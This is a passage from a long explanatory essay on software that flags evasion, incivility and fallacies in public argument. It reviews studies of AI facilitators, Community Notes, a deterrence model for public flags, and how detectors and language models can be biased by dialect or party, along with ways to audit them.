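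An alert is useful only if the moderator can act on it. Wikipedia's rules don't allow administrators to punish people for what they might do, so they join the discussion, steer it back to its subject or remind everyone to stay civil. These steps can backfire. One administrator had found them ineffective because editors assume that an administrator who joins in is preparing to punish someone. A false alarm therefore wastes the moderator's time and, Schluger and colleagues warn, stepping in could at worst shut down a civil conversation.

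Several administrators wanted software to identify the comment that sets off a breakdown, so they could treat the person who provoked it differently from the person who lost their temper. Wikipedia editors use the term "civil POV pushing" for following every rule of politeness while pressing a point of view until everyone else gives up. Schluger and colleagues advise against using current forecasters to assign blame, because these models learn which comments tend to precede attacks, not which ones cause them. In the Alder Street exchange, an evasion detector could at least show the moderator that the resident's question in turn 2 is still unanswered.

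Administrators said in interviews that they wanted the tool and found its scores plausible, but interviews can't establish whether it would lead to better decisions or fewer attacks.

*ArguScale* (2026), a newer system for following many live student discussions at once, detects disagreement instead of danger. It marks a turn when a speaker questions or challenges an idea from an earlier turn, however politely. In one example, a student concedes a point and then asks whether the same law should apply to school projects. *ArguScale* would also mark the resident's turn 2, which questions the claim about the shops. A mistaken mark only leads someone to glance at a turn unnecessarily, because it doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct.

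### A question to the group

A facilitator could say to the whole meeting, "We haven't heard whether anyone has counted the shops' customers. Does anybody know?" If the detector missed an earlier answer, someone can repeat it. That takes a little time, but the facilitator hasn't accused the councillor of anything.

The largest recent use of an AI facilitator is in Sway, a chat platform that Carnegie Mellon University philosophers Cullen and DiBella introduced in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*. Sway pairs students who disagree about a topic. Its facilitator, Guide, joins each chat to ask challenging questions, bring out unstated assumptions and calm tense moments. Sway also offers students a more constructive wording for messages it considers unhelpful.

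*Sway* (2026), by Heterodox Academy, which helped to develop the platform, reports that more than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions have used it. Among students who started at either extreme of the opinion scale, 56 per cent held a more moderate view afterwards. In surveys, 93 per cent of students felt that their partner respected them, and 87 per cent agreed that Guide treated both sides with equal respect.

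These figures compare students before and after a conversation, not conversations with and without Guide, so they don't show how much Guide contributed. Talking to a classmate might have had the same effect. Students who started at the end of the scale could also move only toward the middle, so some would give a more moderate answer the second time even if nothing had changed their minds. And a more moderate answer isn't necessarily more accurate, because the extreme view is sometimes right.

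Sway flagged roughly 1,000 of more than 250,000 messages as unconstructive, or fewer than 0.4 per cent. Even if every flag had been wrong, few students would have received a false alarm. The figure doesn't measure how many unconstructive messages Sway missed.

In *Beyond argumentation*, people argued about political issues with an AI system that used Socratic dialogue (teaching by asking questions). Participants moderated their positions and donated more across party lines. Transcripts showed that they did so by considering more perspectives rather than by making better arguments. Only some of the effects remained a month later.

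*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared arguing with an AI system to similar exercises without one. For people who argued their own side, the AI dialogue reduced hostility towards the other political camp somewhat more than the comparison exercise did, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). For people who argued the opposing side, the dialogue worked no better than writing an essay.

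### A verdict or a question

An assistant can phrase any of these messages as a conclusion or a question. For example, it could tell the councillor, "The summer fair doesn't show that the council can skip counting customers", or ask, "Does a one-day fair show whether a permanent closure needs a customer count?"

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some participants had no help, some read an AI system's explanation, and some read the same kind of information phrased as a question. The questions helped people recognise flawed statements better than the explanations or no help did. They also made people more likely to want to check other sources, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

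The system in this experiment was always right, unlike any existing detector, so the results don't show whether a mistaken question does less harm than a mistaken verdict. A question can also be a verdict, as in "Why did you avoid the resident's question?", which assumes that the person avoided it.

A tutor can ask a whole series of questions. The system in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* debates with a learner who thinks that a fallacious argument is sound. At each turn it does the following:

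1. It checks whether the learner has raised a new point or repeated an old one. If the learner has only repeated an example or assumption, it asks for a new one.
2. Otherwise, it works out what the learner's reply needs. The learner may want an explanation, may have given no evidence, may not have connected the evidence to the claim, or may have made a complete argument with a clear flaw.
3. It chooses one matching response, which is to explain, ask for evidence, challenge the assumption or refute the argument.
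4. A second language model checks that the reply follows this plan.

In one example, the learner thinks a candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. The tutor asks for cases where the friend's actions harmed the candidate's own performance.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulated conversations with this tutor and another 1,000 with GPT-4o, which had simple instructions to act as a teacher. The new tutor kept to its position in 88 per cent of conversations and GPT-4o in 9 per cent. Twenty people then debated with both and rated the new tutor more helpful, at 4.15 out of 5 against 3.35. The researchers did not test whether these participants were better at spotting fallacies afterwards.

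A persistent tutor helps only when it is right. The 20 people debated two US presidential debate passages that participants had voted logically valid. The dataset labels such passages fallacious, but its human labellers agreed only moderately with one another. If a label is wrong, the tutor could talk a learner out of a correct judgement.

### Which form suits which purpose

The choice depends on what the assistant is supposed to improve, and the studies measured quite different things.

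| Purpose | Form with the best evidence | What researchers measured | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful drafting | Private warning | Drafting time and wording | Whether threads stayed civil |
| Making an opponent feel heard | Suggested rewording | Ratings of understanding and respect | Lasting effects, quality of reasons |
| Finding tense discussions | Alert to a moderator | Opinions of nine administrators | Whether moderators made better decisions |
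| Recognising faulty logic | Question instead of an explanation | Accuracy on flawed statements | What happens when the system is wrong |
| Softening extreme opinions | Conversation with AI questions | Opinions and donations | Whether the new opinions were more accurate |

The rewording experiment has the strongest evidence that an assistant can affect another person, but the effect is on respect. Of these studies, only Danry and colleagues' shows that an assistant's feedback made people's judgements more accurate. The evidence for better reasoning within an argument is weaker still, and *Beyond argumentation* found that opinions became more moderate without better reasoning.

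These tools look for hostility, disagreement or faulty logic, so their results provide little evidence about unanswered questions. A private question about the draft seems the best response to evasion to try first, because the speaker can still answer and a mistaken detection embarrasses nobody. A council could test this on a consultation page by showing half of its officials the unanswered question before they post, then counting how many replies in each group answer it.

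## Whether exposing evasion would make public argument more honest

A warning that prompts one official to answer one question does some good, but advocates of these tools hope for more. If speakers expected listeners to notice every dodge, they might answer without any prompting. The argument has four steps:

1. Listeners miss many evasions, so evading a question costs speakers little.
2. Software can point out evasions cheaply.
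3. Listeners who notice an evasion think less of the speaker.
4. Speakers come to expect this and answer more often.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument and covers dishonesty of all kinds. Forethought expects the tools to help individual readers, but expects most of the benefit to come from speakers being more honest because they know that "lies and obfuscation will make them look bad".

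Forethought contrasts two equilibria, or self-sustaining patterns of behaviour. In a high-honesty equilibrium, people expect honesty and look into suspicious statements, so they usually do better by being honest. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lies are so common that nobody seriously penalises them, and liars often benefit. If this is right, a tool might only have to tip a society from the low-honesty equilibrium into the high-honesty one, which may be easier while new technology is changing people's habits. Forethought says only that such tools "could at least conceivably help", and warns that AI could also make the situation much worse.

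Rhetoric highlighting, which would mark sentences that mislead or misrepresent the work they cite, is the closest of Forethought's five proposed tools to an evasion detector. It would target logical fallacies and selective quotation, among other things, but unanswered questions are not on the list. The software would break a text into its stated and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from cited works, and run classifiers for misleading rhetoric. It would then estimate how much each problem matters and show only the most useful flags. Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading, about 600 sentences, would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. Few people would pay that for everything they read, but it is cheap for a speech with thousands of readers, who can all share one set of flags.

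### How often listeners miss a dodge

Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger* (2011), tested the first step in four experiments. In one, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version, but the question was about health care in some versions and illegal drug use in others. Afterwards, viewers had to choose from four options which question the speaker had been asked.

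Among viewers given no special instructions, 88 per cent correctly picked the question that had been asked when the speaker had answered it, but only 39 per cent did when the speaker had dodged it. Of the viewers told to think about whether they liked the speakers, only 25 per cent remembered the dodged question, no better than guessing. Of those told to check whether the speakers answered, 69 per cent remembered it. Rogers and Norton suggest that people normally listen to a debate to form an impression of the speakers, which leaves little attention for checking answers against questions.

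The dodge also barely affected listeners' opinion of the speaker. In another experiment, listeners rated the speaker's honesty, trustworthiness, likeability and ability. The average was 3.46 out of 6 after a straight answer and 3.28 after the dodge, a difference that could easily be chance. When the question was about the War on Terror, the health care answer was a much more obvious dodge, and 70 per cent remembered the question while the speaker's rating fell to 2.75. That supports the third step, at least for blatant dodges.

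An honest speaker who answered the question asked, in the same words but with pauses and "um"s, scored 2.78, well below the 3.24 for a fluent dodge.

In the last experiment, keeping the question on screen during the answer raised the share of viewers who remembered a dodged question from 39 to 88 per cent, without AI or any accusation of evasion. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption, such as "the economy", might help the dodger instead. They report no ratings for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether displaying the question made viewers think less of the speaker.

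The first step therefore has good support, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Depending on the experiment, 39 to 67 per cent of people remembered the dodged question without a caption or special instructions. These figures include lucky guesses, and all four experiments used the same answer in the same staged debate.

### When a flag deters evasion

Whether detection changes a speaker's behaviour depends on what the speaker stands to gain and lose. Suppose the councillor gains b by evading a question instead of answering it, and a public flag costs the councillor c. The detector flags an evasion with probability p and an honest answer with probability f. On average, evading brings b − pc. Answering brings −fc, because honest speakers sometimes get flagged too. Evasion is the worse choice when b − pc < −fc, or

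b < (p − f)c.

Only the difference between p and f matters. If a detector flagged every evasion and every honest answer, the councillor would face the same penalty either way and might as well evade. The table uses invented values of b = 4 and c = 10.

| Evasions flagged (p) | Honest answers flagged (f) | (p − f)c | Does it deter evasion? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 90% | 10% | 8 | Yes |
| 90% | 30% | 6 | Yes |
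| 90% | 60% | 3 | No |
| 50% | 5% | 4.5 | Yes |

The third detector has high recall but doesn't deter evasion, because it flags too many honest answers. The last one deters evasion even though it misses half of all cases.

False alarms also do damage because readers who learn that many flags are wrong will stop taking them seriously. Suppose a flag carries a penalty of 10 when readers are sure it is right, but only 5 when they think it has an even chance of being right. If every speaker would gain 4 by evading, the first detector could not eliminate evasion. Once evasive replies fell to 10 per cent of the total, half of the flags would be wrong and the penalty for a flag would drop to 5. The expected penalty for evading would then be 0.8 × 5 = 4, equal to the gain. If evasion became any rarer, readers would trust flags even less and speakers would again benefit from evading. With the second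 detector, evasion would settle at 40 per cent.

The debate experiments give a very rough idea of realistic values. A fluent dodge scored 0.46 points higher than a halting answer. A blatant dodge scored 0.53 points lower than a subtle one and 0.71 lower than a straight answer. With those figures, p − f would have to exceed 0.65, and perhaps 0.87. The CSE-UOI classifier of presidents' answers reached only about 0.59 on the public test pairs, though it made fewer false alarms on the hidden ones. A politician whose honest answer would lose votes has more to gain from evading than a speaker who hesitates, so the detector would have to be even better, or the flag more damaging.

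Keeping the question on screen largely avoids false alarms, because a straight answer looks no worse when viewers can see the question.

### Evidence from Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social media platform X, is the existing system most similar to public flags for evasion. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate them. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The notes address misleading claims rather than unanswered questions, but they offer a way to test whether public correction changes what people say.

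Requiring agreement across political divides probably keeps false alarms rare. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 97 per cent of the notes examined, all about COVID-19 and vaccines, were entirely accurate. But the requirement also keeps most proposed notes from appearing. X publishes about 9 per cent of them, on average 26 hours after the post, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). In the incentive condition, X has a low f but also a low p.

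AI has made notes much easier to write, as the second step requires. X admitted its first AI note writer in September 2025, and a year later the site was displaying 86 per cent more notes a day from people and AI combined. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that a single AI writer they built produced 52 per cent of the notes X displayed in June 2026.

People still decide which notes appear, and they don't rate enough of them. Laprevotte found 178,783 undisplayed notes that had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older ones, 44 per cent received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule published 35,945 notes that X had not, but the notes that X did publish appeared a median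 of only 0.9 hours sooner. Forethought suggests letting AI predict which notes readers will find helpful and displaying those before the ratings come in. This would raise p, but how often honest posters got flagged would then depend on the AI's predictions.

Delay also means that a note harms the post's author less. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a post gets 46 per cent fewer reposts after a note appears than it would have without one. Over the post's whole life, the reduction is only 12 per cent, because much of the sharing happens before the note. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. But authors seem to keep their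 audience, since *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found no statistically significant fall in their follower counts overall.

The most direct test of the fourth step gave the least encouraging result. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after their first note. For comparison, they used similar posts with proposed notes that X never displayed. Corrected users posted about as often as before (an estimated change of −0.1 per cent, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 2.6). These users also published no fewer posts that a GPT model classified as misleading.

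The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts became 10 per cent more active after a note. They also published about 8 per cent more misleading posts, but that result is only suggestive because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The share of their posts that was misleading didn't detectably change. An earlier review, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X (2025)*, reports that people who receive notes tend to post less often afterwards, but the 2026 study did not find this.

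This is good evidence that notes don't reform the people who receive them. It doesn't rule out the effect Forethought hopes for, because someone who decides not to publish a misleading post for fear of a note never appears in the data. The notes in the study also date from October 2022 to June 2024, before AI note writers made notes more common.

Politicians may care more about public correction. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) describes a randomised field experiment run with a fact-checking organisation. Politicians made fewer incorrect statements for several weeks after a fact-check, but instead of making more correct ones, they tended to say nothing or make unverifiable claims. So public correction can deter people with a reputation to protect from making false statements, but it may also encourage evasive ones. Flagging unanswered questions as well might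 make evasion less attractive, unless speakers learned to get past the detector without giving a real answer.

### If every critic can be told "you do it too"

Speakers flagged for evasion can also limit the damage by pointing to the other side's evasions. In their model of whataboutism, Eliaz and Spiegler examine what happens when this kind of reply is always available. The model is about offensive speech, but its logic could apply to evasion.

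In the model, two equally matched camps have chances to insult each other. The satisfaction a person would get from an insult varies at random between 0 and g. Being condemned reduces a person's satisfaction by 1, and g is somewhat more than 1, so a few people would insult the other camp even if they were certain to be condemned. After an insult, a randomly chosen person from either camp can condemn it or let it pass. Members of the offender's camp who let it pass risk being condemned themselves.

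Condemnation from the offender's own camp always carries a penalty of 1. Condemnation from the rival camp carries no penalty if the offender can cite a case, on a topic at least as sensitive, in which someone from the rival camp gave offence and nobody in that camp objected. Finding such a case depends partly on luck and partly on how the rival camp usually behaves.

Let q be the chance that a rival with the opportunity to condemn an insult does so. Without whataboutism, the share of people who hold back from offensive speech is

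q / (2g − 1),

which is always above zero. With whataboutism, the share in the model's stable equilibrium is

q / (2g − 1) × (q − 2g + 2),

or zero if the second factor is negative. On more sensitive topics, q is higher and g is lower. The figures below are invented but fit the model's assumptions.

| | Sensitive topic | Less sensitive topic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greatest satisfaction from an insult (g) | 1.1 | 1.3 |
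| Chance that a rival condemns it (q) | 60% | 48% |
| People who hold back, without whataboutism | 50% | 30% |
| People who hold back, with whataboutism | 20% | 0% |

Restraint collapses because each camp's bad behaviour gives the other camp an excuse. When fewer people in one camp hold back or criticise their own side, their rivals can more easily find an example to cite in reply. Criticism from outside then deters those rivals less, so fewer of them hold back either. On the less sensitive topic, this continues until nobody holds back. Greater polarisation, which the model represents as stronger feelings on both sides, makes offensive speech and whataboutism more common.

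Flags for evasion could lose their force in the same way. If one party's supporters ran the detector, the other party could answer every flag with an example of the first party's own evasion. Community Notes has some protection against this because a note usually needs support from people on both sides, and in the model, criticism from a person's own side always hurts that person.

The model doesn't by itself justify suppressing whataboutism. In the model, the reply works only when the critic's camp really did let a similar offence pass, so suppressing it would hide a real double standard. The model also leaves out any good the comparison might do, such as shaming the critic's camp into criticising its own members. Eliaz and Spiegler decline to calculate whether society would be better off without whataboutism, partly because a utilitarian calculation would count the pleasure people take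 in offending others.

The collapse also depends on the assumption that a successful "what about you?" cancels the criticism completely. An assistant could try to make that assumption false by keeping the resident's question on screen while the councillor talks about the summer fair. Listeners could then consider whether the residents' association is being inconsistent and still see that nobody has said whether the council counted the customers.

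## Errors that fall more heavily on some speakers

Suppose the council runs an evasion detector on its consultation and later compares two groups of speakers, such as lifelong residents and recent arrivals. In this invented example, each group has given 1,000 replies, and careful labellers have judged 200 from each group to be evasive.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evasive replies flagged | 60 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
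| Straight replies flagged | 40 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Total flags | 100 | 340 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Recall | 30% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |

The detector is equally accurate for both groups, so an overall score would not reveal the problem. But it is four times as likely to flag a straight answer from group B as one from group A, and it misses most of group A's evasions. Although the two groups evade equally often, group B would appear to evade more than three times as often as group A, judging by the number of flags.

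Precision depends on how often people evade as well as on the detector's error rates. If two groups evade at different rates, a detector that makes false alarms can't have the same recall, false-positive rate and precision for both, so the controller has to choose which to equalise. The false-positive rate matters most to honest speakers because it is the chance that a straight answer leads to an accusation.

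Unequal errors can come from the rules a detector applies, the labels it learns from, the model itself, or the choice of whose words to check. The source matters because better training data won't fix a bad rule, and a fair model can still do harm if whoever controls it checks only one side.

### Rules that suit some speakers better

Some feminist philosophers object that a charge of fallacy works best for people who already have authority. Hundleby (2010) explains in *The Authority of the Fallacies Approach to Argument Evaluation* that such a charge interrupts the discussion and leaves it unclear whether the accuser must prove it or the accused must answer it. Krabbe's procedure puts the burden on the accuser, but Hundleby argues that in practice the person with more social status usually decides who bears it.

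Hundleby's main example comes from philosophy. From the 1970s to the 1990s, feminist philosophers argued that it mattered who had developed the discipline's theories. Critics accused them of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin. The feminists had given reasons why the origin was relevant in these cases, but they had so little standing in the field that critics could dismiss them with the label alone.

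Hundleby builds on Walton's account of fallacies but criticizes how they are popularly taught. Students match short, often invented arguments to a list of names and rarely have to defend the match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Argumentation*, 24 of the 30 textbooks she examined taught fallacies in this combative way. Detectors that only name a fallacy do much the same exercise, and researchers test them on LOGIC, a collection drawn largely from quizzes.

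Norms of style can also favour some speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no significant gender differences in how people reason, but describes large differences in how listeners respond to men and women. A woman can seem aggressive just by stating her view. If she declines to explain herself, she may seem incompetent, while a man who does the same seems strong. Burrow (2010), in *Verbal Sparring and Apologetic Points*, argues that cooperative and combative styles are both less available to women than to men, because norms of politeness undermine women's authority.

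A detector that rewards a gentle tone could also be unfair, as Henning (2021) shows in *I Said What I Said*. She studies signifying, a practice in African American English that uses irony, exaggeration and indirect insult. In one family conversation, Henning asks her aunt Sherry why the family calls her "baby Alice" when she is older than her cousin Deborah. Sherry and Deborah then argue about what it means to be the baby of the family, but each addresses her remarks to Henning. Deborah refers to Sherry as "it", and Sherry warns Henning about "a whole lotta peoples" who get jealous.

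A detector would probably see insults and replies addressed to the wrong person. Henning describes a skilled exchange in which the women understand exactly who is disagreeing with whom. In the communities she writes about, refusing to join in can be ruder than the insults, and blunt questions belong to a "work" or "school" style. (She stresses that not all Black women argue this way.)

Unfairness of this kind may not show up in a tool's measured error rate. The CLARITY taxonomy classes an implicit reply as ambivalent even when it gives the requested information. If a tool flagged every ambivalent reply, it would flag more replies from people in a community that prefers indirect answers, but its measured false-positive rate could still be zero because each flag would be correct by the tool's own labels.

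Denise Wales makes a similar objection to pragma-dialectics. *Theoretic bondage* argues that the theory assumes arguers are equal, and so may reinforce inequality when they are not. Feteris, who works in the pragma-dialectical tradition, disagrees in *Commentary on Wales* (1999), arguing that the rules concern what people do and have committed themselves to, not their psychology, that they allow anyone to challenge any position, and that "there is no presumption for the status quo". An analyst who spells out a speaker's unstated premise also does not endorse it by doing so.

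This is a good defence of what the rules say. Under Rule 2, the councillor owes the resident an answer despite having more power, and under Rule 1, nobody could have silenced the feminist philosophers with a label. But the reply doesn't show that following the rules is equally hard for everyone. *A Pragma-Dialectical Response To Feminist Concerns* (2006) describes a woman who criticises how her workplace is run. A male colleague, supported by most of the other men, attacks her personally over several meetings, and she stops replying. The paper considers her silence a deliberate move that the theory cannot interpret. An evasion detector would have the same trouble, and might list her as having left questions unanswered.

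### Labels from people who take sides

A detector trained on human judgments can learn the partisan biases of the people who made them. In *Truth Bias and Partisan Bias in Political Deception Detection* (2018), the communication researcher David Clementson showed American partisans a news interview with a politician, described as either a Democrat or a Republican, who answered every question or dodged one. Viewers tended to believe the politician overall, but supporters of the other party were better at noticing when he dodged than supporters of his own party were.

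If labellers behave the same way, a team drawn mostly from one party will miss more of its own side's dodges. A detector trained on their labels would then have lower recall for that side, like group A in the table. A high kappa would not rule this out, because it measures agreement, and labellers who share a bias can agree perfectly. Hiding the speaker's name helps little with well-known politicians, whose words often identify them. A better check is to recruit labellers from both parties and compare their verdicts on the same replies.

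The best-known evidence of biased labels concerns dialect and offensive language. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Telling labellers that a tweet was probably in that dialect was a partial remedy, because it made them less likely to call the tweet offensive. This suggests that some of the original labels came from misreading the dialect.

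### What the model adds

Large language models can judge an argument without labelled examples, but they bring associations from their training. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models associated the African American English speakers with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. These models are now old, and the study didn't ask them to detect fallacies or evasions. But a model that associates a dialect with negative traits may well also rate its speakers' arguments lower.

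A detector can also build in one audience's point of view. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* has a model label what each sentence does as listeners would perceive it, with instructions to watch for indirectness and covert aggression. This makes sense for sarcasm, since "Yeah, you're right" can express disagreement. But Sherry's family and a stranger would perceive her remarks very differently, so the label depends on which listeners the model assumes.

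Researchers have studied political lean more than dialect. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 212 political issues and thousands of writing requests from real conversations with chatbots into prompts such as "write a blog about AI regulation". It tested eight models from late 2024, including versions of Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, and used one of the Llama models to classify the stance of each text. Even with neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured or opposed 111 of the issues, though some of these leanings are welcome, such as opposition to domestic violence. On the 20 issues where the study compared the models with American voters, all eight were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

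These models wouldn't necessarily judge Republicans' arguments more harshly. A model writing a blog post has to choose what to say about an issue, but it can decide whether a councillor said how many customers drive just by comparing the question with the reply. A political lean could have more effect on verdicts that depend on plausibility or analogy. To judge a "what about you?" reply, for instance, a detector has to decide whether two cases are alike, and partisans often disagree about that.

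Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing judgement in *Beyond Western Politics*. They wrote pairs of statements that differed only in the party or leader named, and asked six models which statement in each pair was more "logically plausible". For the American pairs about parties, the models chose as follows.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linked to something positive | 600 | 48 |
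| Linked to something negative | 43 | 580 |

The skew is enormous, but the design exaggerates it. The models had to choose one statement or refuse, so a model with a very slight preference could choose the same party every time and look completely partisan. The statements also contained no arguments, so the test measured which party the model associated with honesty or corruption. Kumar and colleagues show that a party's name alone can change a close decision. It is still unknown how often the name would change a detector's verdict on a whole exchange.

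An average can also hide biases in opposite directions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. A model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one subject and to the right of strong Republicans on another. If a detector's verdicts followed the same pattern, it could be unfair to Republicans in debates about one subject and to Democrats in debates about another, even if its overall error rates for the two parties were equal.

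### Human referees are biased too

If a council doesn't use a detector, people will still judge who evaded a question. *Label Over Logic?* compares people and models. In January 2026, 505 Americans each rated the logic of 32 news-article comments, half of which contained a fallacy. The researchers chose fairly neutral topics and told participants that the comments were written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance or by AI with human assistance, or didn't say who wrote them. All the comments actually came from people who had AI help. Three language models rated the same comments under the same descriptions.

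The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, where a higher number means better logic. People rated sound comments similarly whatever the description, so the table uses the overall average for those comments.

| Judge | Fallacious comments | Sound comments | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People told "human" | 3.35 | 3.84 | 0.49 |
| People told "human with AI assistance" | 3.37 | 3.84 | 0.47 |
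| People told "AI with human assistance" | 2.59 | 3.84 | 1.25 |
| People told "AI" | 2.53 | 3.84 | 1.31 |
| People told nothing | 2.40 | 3.84 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 3.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 3.38 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19 | 2.85 | 0.66 |

People rated a fallacious comment almost a full point higher when they believed a human had written it. The description of the author changed how people reacted to fallacies with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.44, which means it accounted for 44 per cent of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. For the models, the effect size was below 0.01.

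The models were therefore much more consistent, but not always better at telling fallacious comments from sound ones. People who saw no description separated the two more sharply than any of the three models, while people who thought they were reading a human's work did worse than all three. A council choosing between human and machine referees would need to know how well each can judge and how easily irrelevant information sways them.

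The descriptions made people too lenient with some comments but didn't make them harsher towards sound ones. Partisans in Clementson's study were similarly lenient when they missed their own side's dodges. In both studies, speakers the audience was inclined to trust got the unfair advantage, which researchers would have missed if they had checked only for false accusations.

The models' judgments may not stay steady across parties or dialects. A model can easily ignore a note about who wrote a comment because the note is separate from the comment, but dialect is part of the wording it has to interpret. A speaker's party can also be relevant, since the party's record may bear on a charge of inconsistency.

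People gave hasty generalisations relatively high ratings, while the models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Having both people and models rate each argument could therefore catch some errors, provided that people give their ratings before they see the models'.

### The choice of whom to check

A detector with the same error rates for everyone can still flag one group more often if it checks more of that group's replies. Suppose politicians from two parties each give 1,000 replies, 200 of them evasive, and the detector has 80 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false-positive rate for both. If the operator checks every reply from one party and a quarter of those from the other, the first party gets 240 flags and the second gets 60. An operator could check unevenly on purpose, but it could also happen because one party publishes better transcripts or because readers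 submit mostly their opponents' speeches.

The imbalance grows if the council uses past flags to decide whom to check next. In the example at the start of this section, group B had 340 flags and group A had 100. If the council checked another 2,000 replies in those proportions, about 1,545 would come from group B and 455 from group A. At the same error rates, group B would get about 525 new flags and group A about 45. The ratio would rise from 3.4 to nearly 12, although nobody's behaviour had changed.

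Checking everyone, or a random sample, prevents this. Where that costs too much, the tool can at least show both how many of each speaker's replies it checked and how many it flagged.

### How to audit a detector

A swap audit changes who appears to be speaking and keeps the argument the same. To audit the council's detector, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Collect exchanges that include straight answers and fair challenges as well as violations. Without innocent moves, the audit can't measure false accusations.
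2. Make two versions of each, changing only the speaker's party, name or dialect. Check that the change doesn't alter the facts. "Your party voted for the same closure" may be true of one party and false of the other.
3. Have fluent speakers write and check the dialect versions. In African American English, as Henning explains, "She be workin new research" correctly describes a repeated activity, but "She be 25 years old" is a mistake. Software that scattered "be" through a text would test how the detector reacts to an imitation.
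4. Run each version several times, because some models give different answers to identical text. Those random changes show how much disagreement to expect without any bias.
5. Count the pairs in which the verdict changes, and record which version gets the flag. Report the counts by topic, since opposite biases can cancel out.

Suppose the tester swaps the speaker's party on 500 straight answers. The detector flags 30 only when the speaker belongs to party X and 10 only when the speaker belongs to party Y. The other 460 get the same verdict both ways. If party made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about twice in 1,000 audits, so this is strong evidence of bias. The false-positive rate is 4 percentage points higher when the speaker belongs to party X than when the speaker belongs to party Y.

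A detector can pass this audit and still treat groups unequally. If recent arrivals tend to answer indirectly, changing only their names will leave that difference out. So the tester also needs the detector's error rates for each group on real replies. Measuring them takes a lot of labelled data. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of a group's 100 straight answers, its actual false-positive rate for that group could plausibly be between about 5 and 17 per cent. With 100 wrong flags in 1,000 straight answers, the range narrows to between 8 and 12 per cent.

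Those error rates will be misleading if the verdicts used to calculate them are biased. If the labellers mistake indirect answers for evasions, a detector that makes the same mistake will appear to have no false positives. People who share the speakers' dialect should judge at least some of the replies, and so should supporters of each party. The council's moderators could then rate the same swapped pairs, so that the council can compare the software with the people who would otherwise do the job.

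## How people change their speech when a machine is judging it

Suppose a council adds an evasion detector to its consultation page and makes the flags public, and the number of flags halves within a month. Officials may have started to answer questions, as the council hoped. But some people may have stopped taking part, or speakers may have learned which wordings avoid a flag.

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful, worthwhile speech because they fear the consequences. A council official who half remembers a customer count might normally tell a resident, "I think somebody looked at that, but I'd have to check." If vague replies attract flags, saying nothing is safer, and the resident never learns that a count may exist. Gaming means satisfying the detector without becoming more candid. Both chilling and gaming reduce the number of flags, so the council has to measure other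 things too.

| | Flags | Replies with the requested information | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers answer more questions | Fall | Rise | About the same |
| Speakers hold back | Fall | Fall or stay the same | Falls |
| Speakers game the detector | Fall | About the same | About the same |

False alarms give honest speakers a reason to hold back. If a detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of straight replies and its mistakes are independent, a person who gives ten straight replies has a 65 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. At 20 per cent, the rate for group B in the council's comparison of two groups, the chance is 89 per cent. The councillor has to keep replying as part of the job, but a shopkeeper who came to make one point can stay at home next time. Public flags could drive away people who attend by choice before they change how officials behave.

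### Evidence from government surveillance

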